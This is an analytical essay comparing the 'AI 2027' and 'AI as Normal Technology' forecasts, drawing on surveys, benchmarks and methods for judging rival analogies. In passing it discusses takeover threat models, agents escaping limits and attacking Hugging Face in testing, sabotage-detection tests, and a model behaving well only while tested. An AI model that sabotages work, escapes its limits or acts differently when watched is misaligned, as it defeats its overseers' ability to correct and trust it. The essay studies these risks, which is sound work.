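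The present uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff estimated an average of 4 in an April 2026 internal survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Starting from 1.04 delays the predicted arrival of the automated coder by almost two years, to spring 2030.

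Brendan Halstead gives a 60% probability that an automated coder will arrive by January 2030, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can. Its arrival would complete the five steps to automated coding, but a loss of control requires further steps. If there is a 50% chance that automated coding soon leads to superintelligence, and a 30% chance that people then lose control of it, the probability of losing control this way is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 9%. The 50% and 30% figures are invented, and the uplift measurements provide no evidence about the 30% figure.

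The second number depends on how much of AI research is coding. If coding is a share *s* of the work and AI makes it *u* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ [(1 − *s*) + *s*/*u*]

If coding is half the work, making it 20 times faster makes research only 1.9 times faster, because choosing experiments, waiting for the results and interpreting them still take as long as before. A lab in this position resembles a factory that has put new motors on its old shafts. Rapid acceleration requires AI to take over much of the other half.

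### Where the predictions overlap

*AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* appeared within two weeks of each other. In July 2025 some of the authors attended a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Readers still often treat the two as opposites.

That November, both groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Its central idea is "strong AGI", an AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. The groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, with industries handing tasks over gradually. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or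 stopped being useful.

| | Electricity, in *AI as Normal Technology* | A more capable species with automated research, in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI may beat experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028, but they are a poor guide to real work | AI may beat experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028, and some show how close automated research is |
| Economy before strong AGI | Changes gradually | Changes gradually |
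| The world in 2027 | Much like 2025 | AI automates coding, then research, and becomes superintelligent |
| Effect of AI on AI research | Limited by the need for real-world data and testing | Each generation speeds up work on the next |
| Control of superhuman AI | Possible through limits outside the system | Other controls fail in the end, so alignment is essential |

The third row exaggerates the disagreement. *AI 2027* describes a scenario that its authors considered plausible but faster than they expected. In the joint statement, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Eli Lifland's was 2035. Both groups thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

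Both also say that nobody has solved alignment, that current AIs should not control critical systems on their own, and that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic. Even Narayanan and Kapoor want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

The predictions overlap so much that many results people cite in this debate favor neither view. For example, ordinary economic growth in 2026 and a new benchmark record would each be consistent with both *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*.

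Fast growth in output per hour could be much stronger evidence than slow growth. Suppose someone who finds *AI 2027* convincing gives a 70% probability to growth below 4%, because the acceleration might come after 2030. Slow growth is then only about 1.4 times as probable on the electricity view (95% against 70%), so it should hardly change anyone's mind. Fast growth would be six times as probable on the *AI 2027* view (30% against 5%), so it should change people's minds.

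### How fast AI has improved

The research group Epoch AI reviewed how well 421 people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

| | When they made the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
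| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
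| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(The revenue figures are annualized, and the first was a few months out of date. OpenAI's o3 model soon raised two of the starting scores a good deal, to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, and the organizers updated the survey several weeks after it opened.)

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well but were less accurate about what happened outside the laboratory. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. This suggests that progress on benchmarks is little help in deciding which group is right, since someone can expect high scores and still think they matter less than they seem to.

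People who expected slower progress on benchmarks did badly. In late 2025 the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was only five problems out of 15, but participants in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated AI's scores on several larger tests.

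Other results fell between the forecasts. METR measures the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI completes with 80% reliability. At the pace of *AI 2027*, that length would reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the same date. On May 8 METR put Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was close to the experts' figure with more than seven months to go, while the *AI 2027* figure was about 40 times as high.

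Companies have released much better models since May, and the answer also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on some easily checked jobs that would take a person years, but 90% of the time only on jobs that would take hours or days. An optimist can cite the 90% forecast as a sign that unreliability still holds AI back, and a pessimist can cite the 50% forecast as a sign that it won't for long.

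### How *AI 2027* has done

AI Futures Project has twice graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated in February that measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen by 2.5 points by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 13, but OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. In August, Lifland and his colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

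They got several political and social developments wrong. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as far as they could tell, and the survey they had chosen showed no rise in public attention to AI. Kokotajlo's detailed 2021 essay about what AI would be like in 2026 had the same weakness. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but says that those about social effects were mostly in the wrong direction. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that one can't infer a technology's effects from its capabilities.

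Outsiders have been fairly impressed by *AI 2027*. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* counts 27 of its 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four as behind, and the rest as only emerging or not yet testable. The tracker suggests that the risks are arriving before the raw capabilities expected to produce them. Forecasters at FutureSearch had thought the scenario farfetched and expected research bottlenecks to slow it down. A year later, they found that many of its specific predictions "seem scarily close to our reality".

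A good average doesn't confirm the mechanism, though, because revenue and spending on chips could also grow quickly if AI were the new electricity. The most distinctive prediction in *AI 2027* is that AI would make progress in AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The authors said in February that this was behind schedule, because they had concluded that AI was helping less at the start of the scenario than they had assumed. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher they trust, has since estimated that AI speeds up researchers' work by a factor of about 1.7. Progress speeds up by less, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

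There is some evidence that AI is getting better at the rest of the job. Lifland and his colleagues cite early results in which, on tasks with verifiable results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. If this also holds in real laboratories, where success is harder to check, it would weaken the argument that people will remain the bottleneck.

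The authors moved their forecasts later during 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than he expected (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). These changes show that the authors respond to evidence, but a date that moves by a year and a half within a few months is too unstable to plan around.

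### How *AI as Normal Technology* has done

Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to grade because they predict less. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025. They describe their thesis as almost tautological to anyone who shares their view of how technology affects society.

The economy has so far behaved as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In May 2026 they cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. But *AI 2027* also predicted a fairly normal economy at this stage, and the jobs figures since May fit either view.

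Adoption is harder to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. They also noted that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its more powerful "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. But spending on AI has grown much faster than even the enthusiasts in Epoch's survey predicted. In *AI 2027*, the leading company earns $55 billion a year in 2026, and Lifland and his colleagues report that Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years.

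That growth is some evidence against the view that businesses will take decades to find a use for AI. However, $55 billion equals only about 0.2% of American GDP, and buying AI is only the start of reorganizing around it. Factory owners bought electric motors long before they redesigned their factories.

Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are specific enough to test. They think AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that humans faced no evolutionary pressure to become as good as possible at either. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people's abilities depend on their tools as well as their biology, so better AI could also improve human performance. Anyone designing a fair test would therefore have to decide in advance which tools the people may use.

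Agents have become more independent than either group expected by now. The joint statement predicted that AI would not be able to work on its own for long periods before strong AGI. Six months later, Narayanan, Kapoor and several colleagues examined Google's report that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticized Google for not publishing the code or the very long prompt, but acknowledged growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. The statement also predicted that AI would not independently discover new science before 2029. In May 2026 an AI disproved an open conjecture by Paul Erdős, so that prediction has already failed if mathematics counts as science.

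Both groups made these mistakes, but the mistakes weaken the comparison with electricity more, because it treats AI as something people operate. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will become steadily more independent.

Slow adoption, which the electricity comparison predicts, gives people time to adjust only to harms that come from wide use. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for organizations to adopt it, and they rely on better defenses against such misuse. An AI that escapes from its developer doesn't have to wait either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to come mainly from deploying AI, but OpenAI was still testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Slow adoption did nothing to prevent the attack, which fell far short of the loss of control in *AI 2027* because nobody lost control of anything vital.

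Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would significantly revise his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. This test doesn't specify how to measure success. Coding agents might qualify for a programmer but not for someone who wants a flight to Paris, so two people could look at the same products in December 2026 and disagree about whether he should change his mind.

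### Which past technology will AI rival?

Some forecasters have put probabilities on the comparisons. The writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, the level for a technology of the decade. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters which level AI will reach by 2040.

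| Level | Example | Experts' average probability | Superforecasters' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

These answers are from April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares them with answers from mid-2025. Among people who took part both times, the mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's mean hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The level superforecasters most often chose as the most likely changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

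The experts' mean was about 8, the level of electricity, but they gave levels 9 and 10 a combined probability of 35%, the same as level 8. Many of them therefore take seriously both the optimists' favorite precedent and changes as large as the pessimists' favorite precedent.

The scale measures impact, not danger. An AI that cured most diseases and an AI that killed most people could both reach level 10. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. The rise in the means is evidence that forecasters expect a larger impact from AI than they did a year earlier, but it doesn't show that they fear AI more.

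### What test results would change

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot study on how forecasters would respond to future evidence. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period, in relative terms, as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms.

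The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects, the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Such a result would therefore remove most of the disagreement about acceleration. High scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take people about a day, would make little difference, because many participants already expected them by 2027.

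The participants disagreed far more about the consequences. METR also asked about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every such event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they imagined progress becoming three or ten times as fast, so the gap remained. For instance, tripling estimates of 0.4% and 20% gives 1.2% and 60%.

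Most of the experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform the world. The superforecasters disagreed about whether it would mean AGI, and they doubted that even AGI would transform the world, because they expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit its effects. Much the same obstacles delayed the electric factory, so results from inside AI laboratories may not resolve that part of the disagreement. The study had only 18 participants, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so a larger sample could give quite different medians.

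## How can a dispute between rival analogies be settled?

Events over the next few years may fit both the analogy with electricity and the analogy with a smarter species, so people who want to settle the dispute sooner need a way to compare the analogies themselves. Researchers have tried several methods, mostly on questions much easier than AI risk.

### Listing several cases before forecasting

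The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked in a team that was designing a school course on decision making. He asked everyone how long the team would need to finish a proposal, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked a member with long experience of such work to think of similar projects. The man recalled that about 40% of those teams had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The man had known about the earlier projects when he gave his first estimate but hadn't used them.

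Green and Armstrong (2004, published in a journal in 2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell this story and propose a procedure that makes people use what they know. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible, rates each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and records how it ended. An administrator, rather than the expert, then uses the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast. For example, one expert compared a hostile bid for a telephone company with a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover had succeeded at about the original price, so the forecast was that the telephone company bid would too.

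Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on disguised versions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a quarrel between two countries over a dam, and artists occupying a gallery. For each conflict, experts chose among three to six possible outcomes.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts who listed at least two cases | 56% |
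| The same, if the expert also had direct experience of the closest case | 60% |

The last figure comes from only 23 forecasts, but structured analogies did better than unaided judgment in seven of the eight conflicts. In the 22 cases where an expert's personal forecast contradicted their own analogies, the expert was right 25% of the time, while the administrator's rule, applied to the same analogies, was right 45% of the time.

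Some of the improvement may have come from the experts in the structured group knowing more about such conflicts, rather than from the procedure. Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to the methods at random, and when someone who was supposed to list analogies couldn't think of any, they counted that person's forecast as unaided.

Later results are mixed. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to forecast how many people would take up two government programs, one of which subsidized students' laptops. A simplified version of structured analogies, in which the experts made the final forecast, improved accuracy by 8.4%. The Delphi method, in which experts forecast anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, improved it by 27%. A discussion group improved it by 54.4%,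 but this result comes from a single group of five people who met once over dinner and also used analogies. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, studied private-equity investments and found that using a whole reference class of past deals worked better than using a few that the investor knew well.

All this is decent evidence that several cases are better than one for predicting strikes, takeovers and investments. These events are common, and many experts have lived through a few. But nobody has direct experience of a machine more capable than people in nearly every field, and no past case ended in human extinction.

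The procedure also depends on each expert's own similarity ratings. An optimist might give electricity an 8 and the great apes a 2, and a pessimist might do the reverse. Each would then end up with the forecast they started with. So while the procedure can make a person's forecast consistent with their analogies, it can't reconcile the forecasts of two people who disagree about what AI resembles.

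### Fixing the rule before looking at the cases

Two people could instead agree on which cases count before they look at the outcomes. This should stop either of them from searching fifty precedents and reporting only the worst, but they could still go wrong in other ways.

In *The Global Warming Alarm*, Green (2011) used a rule of this kind to forecast the result of warnings about climate change. Experts and a literature search produced 71 possible analogies. Green kept the 26 that met three conditions: people had forecast a human catastrophe from environmental damage; experts, politicians and the media had endorsed the forecast; and somebody had called for strong action. He reported that none of the 26 forecasts was accurate and that government action did harm in 20 cases. He predicted that the alarm over global warming would also end in harm. The world has since kept warming, much as climate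 scientists expected.

The statistician Andrew Gelman had studied two of the 26 cases. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), he liked the general approach but disputed how Green and Armstrong had scored both cases. One was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Green and Armstrong had marked the warnings as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon protected people from cancer, but most experts think it causes several thousand cancers a year in the United States. Gelman also doubted that a danger with such clear limits was comparable to climate change. So Green had a written rule for admitting cases, but people with a strong view of the subject still decided how each case had turned out.

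The wording of a rule for choosing cases can also favor one side. A rule that selects "past alarms about new technology" will include many fears that came to nothing, because people seldom call a warning that proved right an "alarm", while a rule that selects "disasters that experts failed to foresee" will include only disasters.

The research group AI Impacts has been more open about this problem. It wanted to know how often technologies improve in sudden jumps, which matters to anyone who expects AI to arrive as gradually as electric power did. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a rule for measuring a jump. Suppose a technology at 600 units had been improving by 2 units a year, then reached 800 five years later. It made 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. But the researchers chose their cases without a formal procedure,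 and they warn that the collection leans heavily toward sudden jumps because they were looking for them.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that, among 37 trends, ten events clearly jumped ahead by more than a century, including the first nuclear weapons. Because of how the researchers chose the trends, we can't conclude that about a quarter of technologies behave this way. The measured size of a jump also depends on a judgment about how the earlier trend was growing. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing at a steady or exponential rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth had been speeding up toward a limit, as the data on warships suggest.

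A fair count of precedents for AI would therefore need optimists and pessimists to write the rule for including cases together, and people who don't know which answer helps which side to score the outcomes. If the two sides can't agree on a rule, they can each write one and publish both counts. If the counts differ widely, the two sides disagree about which cases resemble AI, and counting can't settle that. *The Outside View's Domain* makes fun of people who forget this, with a dialogue in which Plato argues that life must come from death because waking comes from sleep. When his companion objects that these are different things, Plato accuses him of ignoring the research on forecasting.

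### Putting the strongest rival beside each analogy

An easier remedy is for anyone who offers an analogy to also offer the best competing one, then explain why the first fits better or where AI falls between them. According to Green and Armstrong, the American officials who approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, relied only on the port of Milford Haven in Britain, which they considered the most comparable site. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 metric tons of oil.

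Some experimental evidence supports considering the opposite case. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people the same kind of conflicting studies on the death penalty that Lord and Lepper had used five years earlier. Asking people to be fair made no difference to their bias, but it largely disappeared when they asked themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way had it reached the opposite result. Someone who admires the electricity analogy could ask whether they would accept an equally loose comparison that ended in disaster.

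Nobody seems to have tested pairing on AI risk, and it has weaknesses. A speaker can choose an unconvincing rival analogy, so someone who believes in the rival should choose it. Listeners may also assume that the truth lies halfway between the two, when both could be wrong. Pairing works best when it shows which fact would decide between the analogies, as it did when Barnett set the golden retriever against the chimpanzee.

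### Replacing the analogy with a chain of causes

People can also drop the analogy and write down what would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, as Carlsmith does in his six-step argument. His *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports the probabilities that superforecasters gave these steps when the forecasting company Good Judgment asked them. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

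| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build very capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that people still want to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
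| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

The step-by-step estimates reveal more about the disagreement than the analogies "apes" and "electricity" would have alone. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps, including the difficulty of making AI safe, and those answers alone would have doubled his total. Their total was still far lower than his because of the last three steps, mainly the fifth, where his figure is eight times theirs. They mostly expected people to stop a dangerous AI before it took over for good.

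Identifying where the two sides disagreed didn't resolve the disagreement. Carlsmith read the superforecasters' arguments and moved only slightly toward their view. He thinks the sixth step is largely a question of ethics, so he gives their forecasting record little weight there. Other reviewers who worked through the same steps gave overall probabilities ranging from 0.00002% to 65%.

The total may also be too low if people treat linked steps as independent. For instance, an AI that has already done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power is probably formidable, which should raise the fifth figure. The superforecasters' direct estimate of the whole risk was 1%, five times the product of their estimates for the steps. However, the product of a group's median estimates for each step doesn't have to equal its median estimate for the whole.

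### What argument alone achieves

Most people who argue about AI risk give talks and answer questions instead of using any of these procedures. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) measured the effect of one such event, held at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

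About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey before and after. They chose a range for the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose by about 6 percentage points. Most people kept the same answer, and 29 of the 35 who changed theirs chose a higher range.

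| Knew the arguments beforehand | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had known nothing at all.)

Newcomers changed their views most, which fits with the forecasters who argued for eight weeks and hardly changed theirs. The fall among the experts means little because it comes from two people. After about an hour, the newcomers had also become more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

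The study has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of sitting in a room with a persuasive speaker and then seeing the same questions again. The speaker is also one of the study's two authors. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them began with risk estimates far above those of most AI researchers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this self-selection, and add that some people may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk afterwards. The researchers also waited until after the talk to ask people how much they had known beforehand, and someone who had just changed their mind might have decided that they hadn't known much.

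An optimist given the same hour might have moved the newcomers just as far the other way, so a change of opinion after hearing one main speaker can't show which analogy is better. It is mostly evidence that the first good argument people hear about AI has a large effect, which is a reason to let them hear the rival analogy on the same evening.

### Electricity against the great apes

The procedures work better together. For example, an optimist who relies on the electricity analogy and a pessimist who relies on the great apes analogy could list the features their arguments need and check which ones are observable in current AI.

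| Feature | Electricity | Humans and other apes | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shaped it | Engineers | Nobody; apes had no say in human evolution | Developers train it and choose which versions to release |
| How well its makers understand it | Well | Apes did not make humans | Partly |
| Whether it pursues goals | No | Yes | Agents pursue the tasks people give them; whether they have lasting goals of their own is in dispute |
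| How able it is compared with those around it | Doesn't apply | Far better at building up knowledge | Better than experts at some work and worse at other work |
| How fast it spreads | Over decades | Over thousands of years | Quickly among users, more slowly through the way firms work |
| Whether those around it can correct or stop it | Yes | No | Usually, though agents have escaped their limits in testing |

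The first row favors the electricity analogy, since people are shaping AI on purpose. The third and fourth rows increasingly favor the ape analogy. Adding up the rows would repeat Mill's mistake of counting similarities. The two sides should instead change one feature at a time and see whether the conclusion changes.

If nobody could correct AI, people would eventually lose control even if it took forty years to spread. If they could always correct it, they would stay in charge even if it spread in five, though those years would be difficult. A brilliant system also doesn't take over if people can reliably stop it. Goals matter mainly because they give a system a reason to resist correction. The choice between the two conclusions therefore depends on whether the answer in the last row will still be "usually" when AI is much more capable than the people watching it.

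Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about nearly the same thing. Koçak and colleagues also found it at the center of the podcast debates, where one side saw AI as an artifact whose makers can foresee and control what it does, and the other saw it as a process that goes beyond what they can foresee. Restating the disagreement this way lets the optimist and the pessimist measure part of it, which they couldn't do with "AI is like an ape".

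Researchers already run small tests of this kind. They tell a capable model to slip faults into its work, and see whether human reviewers with a weaker AI to help them can catch it. To find out what happens as the gap in ability grows, they can make the helper older. The question might then be:

*By the end of 2028, will an independent evaluator find that human reviewers, helped only by AI at least two years older than the model they are watching, catch at least 90% of its attempts to sabotage month-long software projects, while wrongly accusing it in no more than 5% of honest ones?*

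Before the test, the two people have to agree on what the result would mean. Say they accept that the reviewers have an 80% chance of passing if people will be able to correct much more capable AI, and a 30% chance if they won't. The optimist thinks there is a 10% chance that people won't be able to, and the pessimist thinks 70%. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Result | Optimist's probability that people can't correct such AI | Pessimist's probability | Gap in percentage points |
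|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 10% | 70% | 60 |
| One pass | 4% | 47% | 43 |
| One failure | 28% | 89% | 61 |
| Three passes | 0.6% | 11% | 10 |
| Three failures | 83% | 99% | 16 |

One test would not settle the dispute, and a failure would leave the gap about as wide as before, although both people would be more worried. Three independent tests that pointed the same way would nearly close it. Repeating one test on similar models wouldn't count as three, so the evaluators would need to vary the tasks and the kind of model. These tests would narrow the gap more than the real cruxes in the 2023 forecasting study, but only because the example assumes that both people accept the test. A pessimist might reasonably refuse, arguing that a dangerous model would behave well until nobody was testing it. The pessimist would then have to give a pass less weight, but a failure would still count.

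### Are analogies all anyone has?

No test on current systems can show what happens when AI is as far ahead of people as people are ahead of gorillas. Someone could object that analogies are the only evidence on this point, so people might as well use the one they find most convincing.

The objection is partly right. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends modeling and simulation alongside historical comparison for harms that nobody has yet observed, but the numbers in a model need a source. When Carlsmith gave the fifth step a 40% probability and the superforecasters gave it 5%, they had no record of AI takeovers to consult. They probably relied on a general sense of how often people contain disasters, which comes from history. A causal model therefore still relies on history, but only at the steps where nothing better exists, and it lets other people see how much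 of the argument depends on it.

Weak evidence is still weak when nothing better is available, though. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests a way for people to report how little they know. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star is one side in six, which Lohn calls Belief. The evidence against is two sides in six, so a star is still possible on the other four, and Lohn calls this four in six Plausibility. Someone who had to give a single probability might say one in three, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but this would hide that half the die is unknown.

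Lohn applies this to the concerned group's 25% in the 2023 study. That figure could mean that someone is 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety, or that they are 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of safety, and have no idea about the remaining 99.6%. If a skeptic were equally ignorant, the two would disagree much less than their single figures suggest. However, the method doesn't determine what a government should do about a danger with low Belief and high Plausibility, and optimists could quote the Belief figure while pessimists quote the Plausibility figure.

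People who must rely on history for the untested part can at least look for cases that share the deciding feature, which is a weaker party managing a stronger one that it has made. Electricity never resists correction, and the apes never had humans under their control, so neither case fits. Rulers and their armies come closer. The Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought enslaved young men and had them trained as a loyal elite regiment, the Mamluks. In 1250, a few months after he died, they killed his son and took over the country. But many modern armies could overthrow their governments and never try.

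Because these cases ended in different ways, historians could compare them and ask what kept some armies obedient, such as divided commands or officers who reported on one another. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* warns that history never shows what would have happened otherwise, but this problem would weaken a comparison of many armies less than a single story about gorillas. A serious disanalogy would remain, because a sultan was about as intelligent as his soldiers and could guess what they wanted, while people may be unable to guess what a much more capable AI wants.
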